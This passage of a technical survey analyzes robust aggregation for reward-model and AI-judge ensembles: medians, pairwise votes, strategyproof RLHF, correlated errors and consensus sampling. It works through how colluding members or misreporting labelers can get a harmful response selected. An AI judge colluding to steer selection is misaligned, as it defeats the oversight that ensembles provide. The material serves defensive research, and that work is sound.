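| Median | 2.40 | 2.00 | A |
| Trimmed mean (t = 2) | 2.63 | 1.73 | A |
| Krum | 3.50 | 0.70 | A |

Without the colluders, all four rules would choose B. The colluders don't need unusual scores to change the result. If they gave B 0.7 instead of 0.5, all their scores would lie within the honest range, and A would still win under all four rules. With the original scores, taking the minimum would choose B, by 0.5 to 0.2, but the colluders could block B by scoring it below 0.2.

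The median fails because the median scores for A and B come from different members. A's median of 2.4 comes from a fairly lenient member, who gives B 2.9. B's median of 2.0 comes from a stricter member, who gives A only 1.5. The colluders have made the rule compare a lenient score for A with a strict score for B. For B to be sure of winning, every honest member would have to score it more than 0.9 above A, which is the difference between the second and fourth honest scores for A.

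Choosing the response with the highest median score can select one that most members score lower, even when no member is adversarial. Suppose seven members score one response 10, 10, 10, 5.0, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.9, and another response, in the same order, 5.2, 5.2, 5.2, 5.1, 0, 0 and 0. Six of the seven score the first response higher, but the second wins because its median is 5.1 and the first's is 5.0. Laslier (2012), in *On choosing the alternative with the best median evaluation*, proves that picking the best median is equivalent to discarding half the voters and then making the least satisfied of the rest as satisfied as possible. He also finds that when voters are spread along a line and each prefers options near a personal ideal, a majority rejects the best-median outcome in favor of alternatives that also raise total satisfaction. In a reward ensemble, the half that this rule ignores may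 include the members that detected a danger.

### Comparing before aggregating

A simple repair is to compare the two responses within each member before aggregating. Subtracting A's score from B's gives +0.5 for each honest member and −3.0 for each colluder. The median difference is +0.5, so B wins. B also wins a majority vote, five to two.

Subtraction cancels each member's general leniency or strictness on the prompt, which was the only thing the honest members disagreed about. The range guarantee then applies to the differences. If fewer than half of the members are adversarial and every honest member prefers B, the median difference lies between two positive honest differences, so B must win. In the earlier panel of three, where one adversary got a harmful response selected, the differences in favor of the safe response were 0.1, 0.2 and −1. Their median is 0.1, so the safe response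 wins under this method.

This change does not alter which response the mean selects, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. The average difference in the example is −0.5, so A still wins. The size of the colluders' −3.0 does not affect the median of the differences, and with an odd number of members and no ties, the median's sign always matches the majority vote.

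With two colluders among seven members, B needs the votes of four of the five honest members, so A still wins if two of them mistakenly rank it above B. The number of mistaken members required is the same as in the table of probabilities, but there a member only had to be lenient.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about people with conflicting preferences. It treats an AI system's work as a set of two-way choices, each settled by a separate vote in which an extra vote for an option can never hurt it. Every such procedure is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. It is also unanimous, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, the system follows them. The proof depends on reducing each report to a direction, so that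 exaggeration has no effect.

### Cycles and lost intensity

With three or more responses, pairwise votes may not produce a ranking. Suppose three honest members rank the responses A > C > B and two rank them C > B > A. Among these five, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. Two colluders now submit B > A > C. B then beats A by 4 to 3, but A still beats C and C still beats B, so no response beats both of the others.

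| Pair | Honest votes | With colluders |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 3–2 | 5–2 |
| C against B | 5–0 | 5–2 |
| A against B | 3–2 | 3–4 |

A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. A knockout that compares A with C and then the winner with B would select B, although every honest member ranks B below C. The order of the matches determines the result, so a designer who uses knockouts should not let an adversary influence the order.

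One remedy is to choose the response whose worst head-to-head defeat has the smallest margin. A loses by at most one vote, while B loses to C by at least three however the colluders vote, so they cannot get B selected under this rule. They could still make C win by ranking it first. The rule is Condorcet-consistent, meaning it selects any response that beats all the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that such rules are less open to manipulation than averaging ranks.

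Another option is to subtract each member's average score over all the candidates and then take medians. Each response gets a single number, so cycles are impossible, but the guarantee for unanimous honest members is lost. Suppose two honest members both score A 0 and B 0.5, but one scores a third response, C, −10 and the other scores it +10. Their disagreement about C alone moves their centered scores for A to 3.17 and −3.5. An adversary that scores A 4, B −4 and C 0 then makes A win, with a median of 3.17 against −3.0 for B. This can't happen with only two responses, because centering is then equivalent to taking the difference between the two scores.

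Pairwise voting also discards the strength of preferences. If four honest members score a harmful response 0.1 points above a safe one and three others score it five points below, the harmful response wins the vote, even though the safe one has the higher mean score by about two points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no limit for one of their voting procedures, random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides. The worst case arises when a small group cares intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the procedure lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare, because preferences did not have that structure.

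We can be less comfortable about safety, where the typical worry is a flaw that few members detect. But a rule that gives weight to strong objections also gives weight to objections an adversary fakes.

### Labelers who misreport

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies misreporting by the human labelers who supply the data. Each of k labelers compares pairs of responses, and a training method turns all the comparisons into a policy, a rule for choosing responses. In the paper's model, each response has d known features and each labeler has d weights. A response's value to a labeler is the sum of its features, weighted by that labeler's weights. The aim is to maximize the average value over all labelers.

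The paper's simplest example has two labelers and two responses. Response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and response b has (0.75, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. If both are truthful, a wins because it is worth 0.5 to each labeler, for a total of 1, while b's total is 0.75. But labeler 1 can claim to dislike the second feature, reporting weights of (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This cancels labeler 2's weight on that feature, so b wins. Labeler 1's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to zero.

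One strategic labeler can do almost unlimited damage to a method that maximizes average value. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which all the other labelers mildly value one feature, and response a has a lot of it. Response b has a tiny amount of the feature the strategic labeler wants and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. The strategic labeler gets b chosen by claiming to value the third feature as strongly as the method allows. It gains very little from this, but the others lose almost all the value they would have gotten from a. Limiting the size of each labeler's weights does not prevent this, because one labeler at the limit can outweigh many with mild preferences.

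The same incentive exists when participants submit reward models directly. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share a fine-tuned model. The provider rescales every reward model to a common maximum or a common total, then trains for the highest combined reward, with the usual penalty for drift. Rescaling does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. A group that gives even its least favorite response some positive value can always gain by scoring that response lower, whatever the others report. Sun and colleagues restore the incentive to report honestly by charging each group according to its effect on the others. Such payments suit hospitals that share a training bill, but they do not deter an adversary that is willing to pay.

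### The cost of full strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments, any strategyproof method with k labelers has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k. Suboptimality here is the shortfall from the best achievable average value, which is about 1 in the cases they use. With seven labelers, the method could lose 86% of that value.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature. A labeler's first choice is worth 1, the second choice just under 1, and everything else almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can elect at least three candidates and is strategyproof for all possible preferences must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

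Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favorite last. The dictator's favorite has an average value of about 1/k and the second choice has an average of nearly 1, so the shortfall is about (k − 1)/k. A rule that can elect only one of two fixed candidates avoids dictatorship, but it does even worse when everyone considers both of them nearly worthless. Randomizing doesn't help either. A strategyproof random rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two candidates, so it will rarely choose a compromise that everyone ranks second.

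This is consistent with the result on voting over separate pairs, because the theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and a majority vote between them is strategyproof. The problem arises only with three or more options, as cycles do.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting which policies are available. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable):

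1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, wider in directions about which the comparisons reveal little.
3. Pick one point from each labeler's region, take the median of each weight separately, and collect all the medians that can arise in this way.
4. Rate each policy by its expected value under the least favorable of these medians.
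5. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

The main assumption is that the average feature values policies can achieve form a d-dimensional box (a hyperrectangle), so a policy can set each feature high or low regardless of the others. The best policy then sets a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, so labelers are in effect voting for more or less of each feature. An outvoted labeler that wants more of a feature cannot change the median's sign by exaggerating, and voting for less could only hurt that labeler. With unlimited data, this makes the algorithm exactly strategyproof.

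For a single prompt, the candidates would have to include every combination of high and low values of the d features, which takes 2^d responses, or 1,024 for ten features. Real responses seldom vary this freely, since a very short answer cannot also be very detailed.

With limited data, estimation errors can flip the sign of a small weight, so honesty is only approximately optimal. If each labeler makes N comparisons, then with probability 1 − δ labeler i can gain at most

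constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / N)

by misreporting. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The coefficient κᵢ measures coverage, meaning how well labeler i's comparisons inform the value of every possible policy. Guarantees for learning from a fixed data set usually require coverage of the best policy only. Here a misreport might lead to any policy, so the data must cover them all. Labelers can't manipulate κᵢ, because it depends on which pairs they receive and not on their answers.

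Ignoring logarithms and coverage, the bound on suboptimality has two terms, of order √(d/k) and k√(d/N), where k is the number of labelers and N is the number of comparisons per labeler. Increasing k shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, so N must grow in proportion to k² to keep the second term constant.

The first term depends on a lemma that the median of many labelers' weights converges to their average, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. Suppose equal numbers of labelers have weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), and each feature can range from −1 to 1. Two-thirds of the labelers have a negative weight on each feature, so the algorithm sets all three features to −1, which is worth −1 to every labeler. Setting all three to +1 would be worth +1 to every labeler, and adding more labelers in the same proportions would not change the algorithm's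 choice. The cause is again that the algorithm ignores how strongly labelers care about each feature, so all of them get their preferred value on the two features they care about least but not on the one they care about most.

### Self-interest and malice

A strategyproof method removes the incentive to lie, but an adversary that sincerely prefers harmful responses has no need to. Random dictatorship and majority voting on each pair are both strategyproof. Suppose two of seven members always favor the harmful response in a pair and the other five always favor the safe one. Majority voting never selects the harmful response, but random dictatorship, which follows one member chosen uniformly at random, selects it 29% of the time.

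Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if labelers always choose the option they prefer, ordinary training on pooled, anonymous labels behaves much like random dictatorship. On average, the model affects each person's welfare as if it answered every query by drawing a labeler at random and giving the response that labeler prefers. This is consistent with the finding that one labeler can ruin a method that maximizes average value. That method estimates how strongly each labeler feels, so a labeler can exaggerate, whereas pooled labels from fully consistent labelers record only which options they prefer.

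*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives up strict strategyproofness and instead limits how much a group can gain by manipulation, based on its true share of the population. Influence in proportion to size is a reasonable aim for fair representation, but it is too much to allow adversaries, because the designer wants a hostile fifth of the members to have no influence.

Strategyproofness also covers only labelers acting alone, and a coalition can still gain by trading votes. Suppose two of five labelers each have a weight of 3 on their own favorite feature and −1 on the other's, and the remaining three oppose each feature by two to one. If everyone is truthful, both features lose three to two, and each of these two labelers gets −3 + 1 = −2, which neither can improve by misreporting alone. If the two agree to support each other's favorite, both features win three to two, and each gets 3 − 1 =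 2.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit a dishonest labeler to adopting one false set of weights and answering every comparison accordingly, with the usual random noise. An attacker who plants a backdoor instead chooses particular comparisons to mislabel. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the deliberate corruption of samples as a separate line of research with different methods.

### From labelers to reward models

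The supplier of a reward model might benefit from the policy that the model helps to train, even though the model itself normally does not. For example, a company could offer a reward model that slightly favors answers recommending the company's products. The theory of strategic labelers describes such a company's incentives well.

The loss of (k − 1)/k matters less for an ensemble. It arises when labelers have conflicting preferences and the designer wants to satisfy all of them without giving any a reason to lie. Honest reward models are generally meant to estimate the same thing, and the designer doesn't need to satisfy them. When all labelers have identical weights, the median and the average coincide, so the first term in the bound of Kleine Buening and colleagues vanishes, but the factor k in the second term remains.

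Their algorithm is hard to transfer. It takes the median of each weight across labelers, which makes sense only if each weight refers to the same feature for every labeler. Separately trained reward models develop different internal features, so the tenth weight of one has no relation to the tenth weight of another. The algorithm would suit an ensemble whose members are different final layers on one frozen network, but those members would share any blind spots in that network. Pairwise voting needs only each member's ranking of the two responses, so the members don't have to share features or even a scale.

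## Proofs about correlated errors: what happens when honest members fail together

The earlier failure probabilities for a median of seven are based on the assumption that honest members err independently. When their errors are correlated, the median fails far more often, even without any colluders.

### Colluders and honest errors add up

In an ensemble with an odd number of members n, f colluders and h honest members that overrate a bad response together give it a high median when

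f + h ≥ (n + 1)/2

Honest members with a shared blind spot therefore count toward the breakdown point, just as adversaries do. If three of nine members overrate the same kind of response by mistake, the ensemble tolerates only one adversary on those responses, instead of four.

Suppose each honest member of an ensemble of nine overrates a given bad response 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, the number of honest members that err, h, follows a binomial distribution. With no colluders, at least five of the nine honest members must err for a majority to overrate the response, and the probability of this is 0.09%. With two colluders who also overrate it, only three of the seven honest members must err, and the probability rises to 2.6%.

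To model correlated errors, let some bad responses be more deceptive than others. Each has its own probability p of misleading an honest member, and for a given p the members err independently. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters a = 0.15 and b = 1.35, its mean is a/(a + b) = 0.1, so each member still errs 10% of the time. The correlation between two members' errors is 1/(a + b + 1) = 0.4. Most bad responses then mislead nobody, and a few mislead almost everybody. The probability that exactly h of m honest members err is

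C(m, h) × B(a + h, b + m − h) / B(a, b)

where C(m, h) is the number of ways to choose h members from m, and B is the beta function. Adding this up over every h that satisfies the failure condition gives the last column of the table.

| Colluders among 9 | Honest errors needed | Failure, independent errors | Failure, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% | 8.6% |
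| 2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 41.0% | 23.9% |

Correlated errors alone raise the failure rate here from 0.09% to 7.1%, whereas two colluders raise it to only 2.6% when errors are independent. When errors are already correlated, adding two colluders makes failure only about 1.5 times as likely.

In the last row, by contrast, correlation makes failure less likely. With four colluders, a single honest error is enough to cause a failure, and correlated errors fall on fewer responses. On 76% of bad responses, none of the five honest members errs, compared with 59% if they err independently.

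If a search finds ten bad responses, and errors on different responses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a high median is 0.9% when honest members err independently of each other and there are no colluders. Two colluders raise it to 23%. When honest members' errors are correlated, the chance is 52% without colluders and 69% with two.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model, also with nine voters. They err independently at one rate in normal conditions and at another during a shared failure, so the number of wrong votes follows a mixture of two binomial distributions. The paper also considers a hierarchy in which three groups of three each pass on their majority verdict. When each voter errs independently 10% of the time, this hierarchy fails 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for a direct vote of all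 nine. The hierarchy is also easier for colluders to control, because four are enough if two sit in each of two groups, while a direct vote requires five.

### More members do not remove the risk

When honest members err independently and less than half the time, a large enough majority is almost never wrong. In the beta model, however, a very large ensemble without colluders still fails on every response with p above one half, and these make up 6.4% of bad responses. Going from nine members to an unlimited number lowers the failure rate by less than one percentage point.

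Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that the error rate approaches a fixed limit in a related model with uniform pairwise correlation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits them with the limit for a majority vote and writes it as

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is each member's error rate and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Each member in this model has a hidden, normally distributed signal and errs when the signal falls below a threshold. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between hidden signals, which is higher than the correlation between errors. At an error rate of 10%, an error correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a signal correlation of about 0.69, and the limit is 6.2%, close to the result of the beta model.

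Using 0.4 in the formula instead would give 2.1%, which understates the risk by two-thirds. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often an ensemble fails. Chen studies how often all models are wrong on the same question, because no vote can then produce a right answer. He proves that for three or more models, this rate can differ between ensembles with identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations.

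His example has three models that are each wrong half the time. Any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, as independent models would be, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The following two distributions fit this description.

| Models wrong | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 25% |

The three models are never all wrong at once under the first distribution, but they are all wrong 25% of the time under the second. Yet a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time under the first and only 25% under the second. It would be wrong 50% of the time if the three models were fully independent. A low rate of total failure therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote.

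The ensemble of nine has the same ambiguity. Chen also considers a common-shock model, in which all members err together with some probability and otherwise err independently. If the shock occurs 4.3% of the time and each member otherwise errs 6% of the time, each member's error rate is 10% and the pairwise correlation is 0.4, as in the beta model.

| Event, for 9 members | Beta model | Common-shock model |
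|---|---|---|
| All nine honest members err | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median fails, no colluders | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Median fails, two colluders | 11.0% | 4.9% |

Two colluders add little in the common-shock model, because the ensemble usually has either failed completely already or made too few honest errors for them to exploit. In the beta model, many responses mislead three or four honest members, and these are the ones colluders can get the ensemble to accept.

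Chen proves that the discrepancy can also grow with the size of the ensemble. A standard model with normally distributed hidden signals and one common factor can match the common-shock model for every pair of members. As members are added, the standard model's predicted rate of total failure approaches zero, while the true rate never falls below the probability of the shock, so the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate grows without limit.

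A designer who wants to know how often a median of nine will fail should therefore count joint failures directly, on responses known to be bad. A joint failure here means that at least 5 − f honest members overrate the same response, where f is the number of colluders the ensemble is supposed to withstand. Measuring rare joint failures takes many test responses, which is probably one reason people report pairwise correlations instead.

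### RoPoLL's accuracy bounds

The range guarantee for the median does not limit how far the honest scores are from the truth. *RoPoLL* proves a bound on the geometric median's distance from the truth. In its model, each judge scores a response on d attributes, such as helpfulness and honesty. With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

On any given response, a judge fails with some probability, and its scores can then be anything. The average failure probability is α, which must be below 1/2. A judge that does not fail gives scores that are correct on average, with random errors of scale σ, and all judges are independent of one another given the true scores. The theorem also uses a margin β, between 0 and 1/2 − α, to allow for more judges failing or missing the truth than expected. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nβ²/2), the distance between the geometric median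 and the true scores is at most

(1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β) × R

R is the radius within which a working judge's scores usually fall, and it is proportional to σ. The proof first shows that, with the stated probability, at least a fraction 1 − α − β of the judges' scores fall within R of the truth. It then uses geometry to show that if that many points lie within R of some location, the geometric median must lie within the stated distance of that location. This second step holds wherever the other points are, so it holds even if the failed judges collude.

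The guarantee is weak for a small panel. With one attribute and α = β = 0.2, the constants in the proof, which RoPoLL does not optimize, allow an error of about 10σ. With nine judges, the proof guarantees only that this bound holds with probability at least 16%. Raising that probability to 95% would take 150 judges.

Adding judges raises the probability that the error stays within the bound, but does not shrink the bound. The full text of *RoPoLL* rejects an earlier claim that the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, although the abstract on the conference website still gives that rate.

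Real judges are not independent, so the paper extends the theorem to correlated ones. Independence matters only when counting how many judges land near the truth. The extension replaces that step with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance of the count. The error bound stays the same, but the success probability becomes

1 − 1/(β² N_eff), where N_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N_eff, the effective number of members, is the number of independent members that would carry the same information as n correlated ones. Here ρ is the correlation between one judge landing near the truth and another judge doing so.

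Since β is less than 1/2, β² is less than 1/4, and the term subtracted from 1 is more than 4/N_eff. If N_eff is 4 or less, that term exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees only that a probability is greater than a negative number, which is always true. N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. *RoPoLL* reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 on two benchmarks, which cap N_eff at 2.2 and 1.9. For judges like these, the bound is uninformative at every panel size. It could be informative only if the correlation were below 0.25.

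The paper calls the guarantee "non-trivial" for the margins used in practice and says that it suffices when N_eff is about 1.5 to 2 and β is about 0.1 to 0.2. But even at the favorable end of both ranges, where N_eff = 2 and β = 0.2, the formula gives 1 − 1/(0.04 × 2) = −11.5.

The geometric median may still work when the bound gives no guarantee, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst distribution with a given variance, and real panels may behave much better. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version, would give a success probability of at least 1 − 1/(1 + β² N_eff), which is always positive but only 7% when N_eff = 2 and β = 0.2. The paper's experiments with corrupted judges are better evidence for the method.

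### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab study numerical scores instead of right and wrong votes. Suppose all members have response-dependent errors of variance σ², with an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n = σ² / N_eff

which approaches ρσ² as members are added. In the simplest case, each member's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for everyone and uⱼ is particular to member j. Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by n but leaves c, the common-mode error, untouched.

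Robust rules do not remove the shared error c either. If every score rises by c, so do the median, the trimmed mean, the minimum, the geometric median and Krum's output. If only the honest members have the error, the median still lies within the range of honest scores, but that range has shifted by c.

Unequal weights can help when some members are more alike than others. Afrin and Shihab give the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error, which depend on the errors' covariance matrix. Suppose six of nine members are exact copies of each other, the other three are independent, and each member's error has variance 1. Equal weights give the combined error a variance of 0.48. The best weights give a quarter of the total to each independent member and split the remaining quarter among the six copies, which lowers the variance to 0.25.

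This weighting is risky if one of the independent members is adversarial, because that member's weight rises from 1/9 to 1/4. An adversary that behaves normally during calibration can gain influence by making errors unlike the other members'. The weights also do not correct a bias that does not show up in the calibration data.

### Searching for the shared error

Variance describes the error on a typical response, but best-of-K selection looks for responses with unusually high scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from the average offset on the prompt, the selected response's expected overstatement is at most

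√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the ensemble's error. More generally, it is a number that limits how often large errors occur.

The overstatement of the selected response cannot exceed the largest error among the K candidates, so the proof bounds the expected value of that largest error. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all K errors. Each term in the sum has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2), so the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes this expression and gives the bound √(2v log K).

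For K = 64 and members with unit variance, the bounds are as follows.

| Members | Correlation | Variance v | Bound on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 2.88 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.458 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.39 | 0.390 | 1.80 |

Nine members whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent members, close to Kohli's estimate of about two for a panel of nine judges. Their bound is twice what it would be if they were independent, and adding any number of members at the same correlation barely improves it. Three independent members would have a smaller bound, 1.67, than these nine.

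The bound grows slowly with K, the number of candidates. Squaring K from 64 to 4,096 multiplies the bound by √2, so for nine correlated members it rises from 1.95 to 2.76. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit twice as high for the quality lost compared with the best candidate, because that candidate may also be underrated. In their simulations with normal errors, which covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average loss never exceeded 12% of this limit, and the average largest error never exceeded 79% of its own bound.

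The formula can be badly wrong if v is only a measured variance. Suppose an ensemble overrates one response in a thousand by 10 points and is accurate on the rest. The variance is only about 0.1, so the formula would give 1.2 points for K = 1,000. But 1,000 responses have a 63% chance of including an overrated one, so the expected largest error is 6.3 points. A shared backdoor would produce errors of this kind. Afrin and Shihab say explicitly that a variance alone does not justify the assumption behind their theorem.

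Afrin and Shihab also extend the theorem to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The limit on errors must then hold at every step, whatever the search has already found. This condition is hard to meet because such a search tends to move toward responses that the ensemble overrates. They say the condition can fail when a policy is trained against the ensemble.

### Training against an average

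*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift from the original model. The policy is optimal for the mean score of n reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs with different random seeds. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the distribution's average reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members.

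If the reward models are unbiased, their average is the true reward, and training with a large ensemble is almost as good as knowing the true reward. If they share a bias, training converges just as reliably to the policy that is best for the biased reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that this explains the "herding" Eisenstein and colleagues observed, in which ensembles removed the errors of individual models but kept the errors the models shared.

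The strength of the drift penalty, λ, determines how much a shared error affects the policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then normalizes. If every member overrates a response by one point, its odds relative to a correctly scored response rise by a factor of exp(1/λ). Regardless of the number of members, this factor is about 2.7 for λ = 1 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

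A weak penalty can also make the 1/√n rate uninformative in practice. The rate omits a constant factor that can be as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ in the worst case, where M is the largest possible size of a reward. With M = 1, this is 7.4 for λ = 1 and almost five billion for λ = 0.1. Real ensembles may be far from this worst case, but a developer cannot conclude from the theorem alone that ten members are enough. The theorem also assumes a plain mean and no adversaries.

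### What disagreement cannot show

Disagreement among members is a tempting warning sign, since it requires no outside information. Afrin and Shihab measure it as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. If all members have the same offset on a prompt, its expected value is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (n − 1)/n

The disagreement among members and the variance of the mean's error always add up to σ². For nine independent members with unit variance, disagreement is 0.89 and the variance of the mean's error is 0.11. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the figures are 0.54 and 0.46. As the errors become more correlated, the ensemble appears more certain because its members disagree less, but its average becomes less accurate.

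High disagreement can be equally misleading. Members with different offsets on a prompt will disagree about the absolute score of every response, even if they all score the same response highest. Large individual errors also produce disagreement, although they may cancel when the scores are averaged.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that the members' scores cannot identify a shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions, so a more sophisticated analysis of the scores alone would not help. Suppose that every member gives a response a score of 7. Its quality may be 7, or it may be 4 with every member overrating it by 3. In general, adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

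If honest members already overrate the response that colluders want, the colluders only have to agree with them. Their scores then look normal and reduce the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check the response.

An outside measure of quality, such as a human rating or a test of whether a program runs correctly, can reveal the shared error. But if the measure is noisy, its noise enters every member's estimated error in the same way and looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the scores with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated removes this distortion.

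## Proofs for methods that can abstain or consult an outside check

Every rule so far must return an answer using only the members' scores. A system can do more if it can abstain or consult information from outside the ensemble.

An ensemble can abstain whenever its members disagree, but they may also agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four language models was unanimous on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 99.5% of its unanimous answers were right. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of specialist knowledge, only 77% and 70% of unanimous answers were right, because the models shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical exam questions, where the level of final agreement distinguished right from wrong consensus hardly better than chance.

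### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine models that write responses instead of scoring them. Each of the n models must be able to produce a response and to report how likely it was to produce any given one. The user chooses s, the number of models presumed safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm then works as follows:

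1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Look up the probability that each model gives to y, and sort these n probabilities.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest divided by the average of all n.
4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R rejections.

The proof of safety is short. The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels the denominator, so a round returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest. Now take any set of unsafe responses. For each response in the set, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. One round therefore returns something unsafe with at most the average risk of the s safest models, and over R rounds

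risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The argument works for every set of unsafe responses at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

Let Z be the sum, over all possible responses, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Z is the chance that a round succeeds, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R.

In this constructed example, two of three models are safe and s = 2. The adversary always produces the harmful response C.

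| Response | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Adversary | Average of two smallest | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 60% |
| B (harmless) | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.195 | 60% |
| C (harmful) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 3% |

A randomly chosen model would produce C 34% of the time. For consensus sampling, Z is 0.405, with these results:

| Rounds R | Abstains | Returns C | Bound on returning C |
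|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% |

No other probabilities would let this adversary get C returned more often. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the adversaries' influence amounts to choosing one of R responses drawn from the safe models, or none.

The risk bound does not require an honest majority. If two of five models are safe and s = 2, the bound holds against three colluders. But the colluders can prevent the system from ever returning a safe response by giving every safe response a probability of zero, which makes the two smallest probabilities zero. Setting s too high is more dangerous. If safe model 2 in the example also became an adversary that always produces C, while s stayed at 2, any response the algorithm returned would be C.

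### Overlap between safe models

To limit abstention, the safe models must form a majority and give reasonably high probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues measure their overlap by taking the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each response and adding these up. In the example it is 0.40 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.80. With a safe majority, the probability of abstaining is at most

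(1 − overlap/s)^R

For five rounds this gives 7.8%, close to the actual 7.5%.

The same paper analyzes a simpler construction, the median distribution, which weights each response by the median of its n probabilities and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a majority of the models are safe, the median distribution's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by those models' overlap. The bound holds because each median lies between the smallest and largest safe probabilities for that response. Each median is therefore at most the sum of the safe probabilities, and the medians add up to at least the overlap. In the example, the medians are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.01, so the harmful response gets 1.25% of the total, within the bound of 0.02/0.80 = 2.5%.

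Kalai and colleagues know of no efficient way to sample from the median distribution. They prove that consensus sampling achieves the best possible tradeoff between how often it abstains and the worst-case ratio of its risk to the safe models' risk. The median can still do better on a particular harmful response, as it does here.

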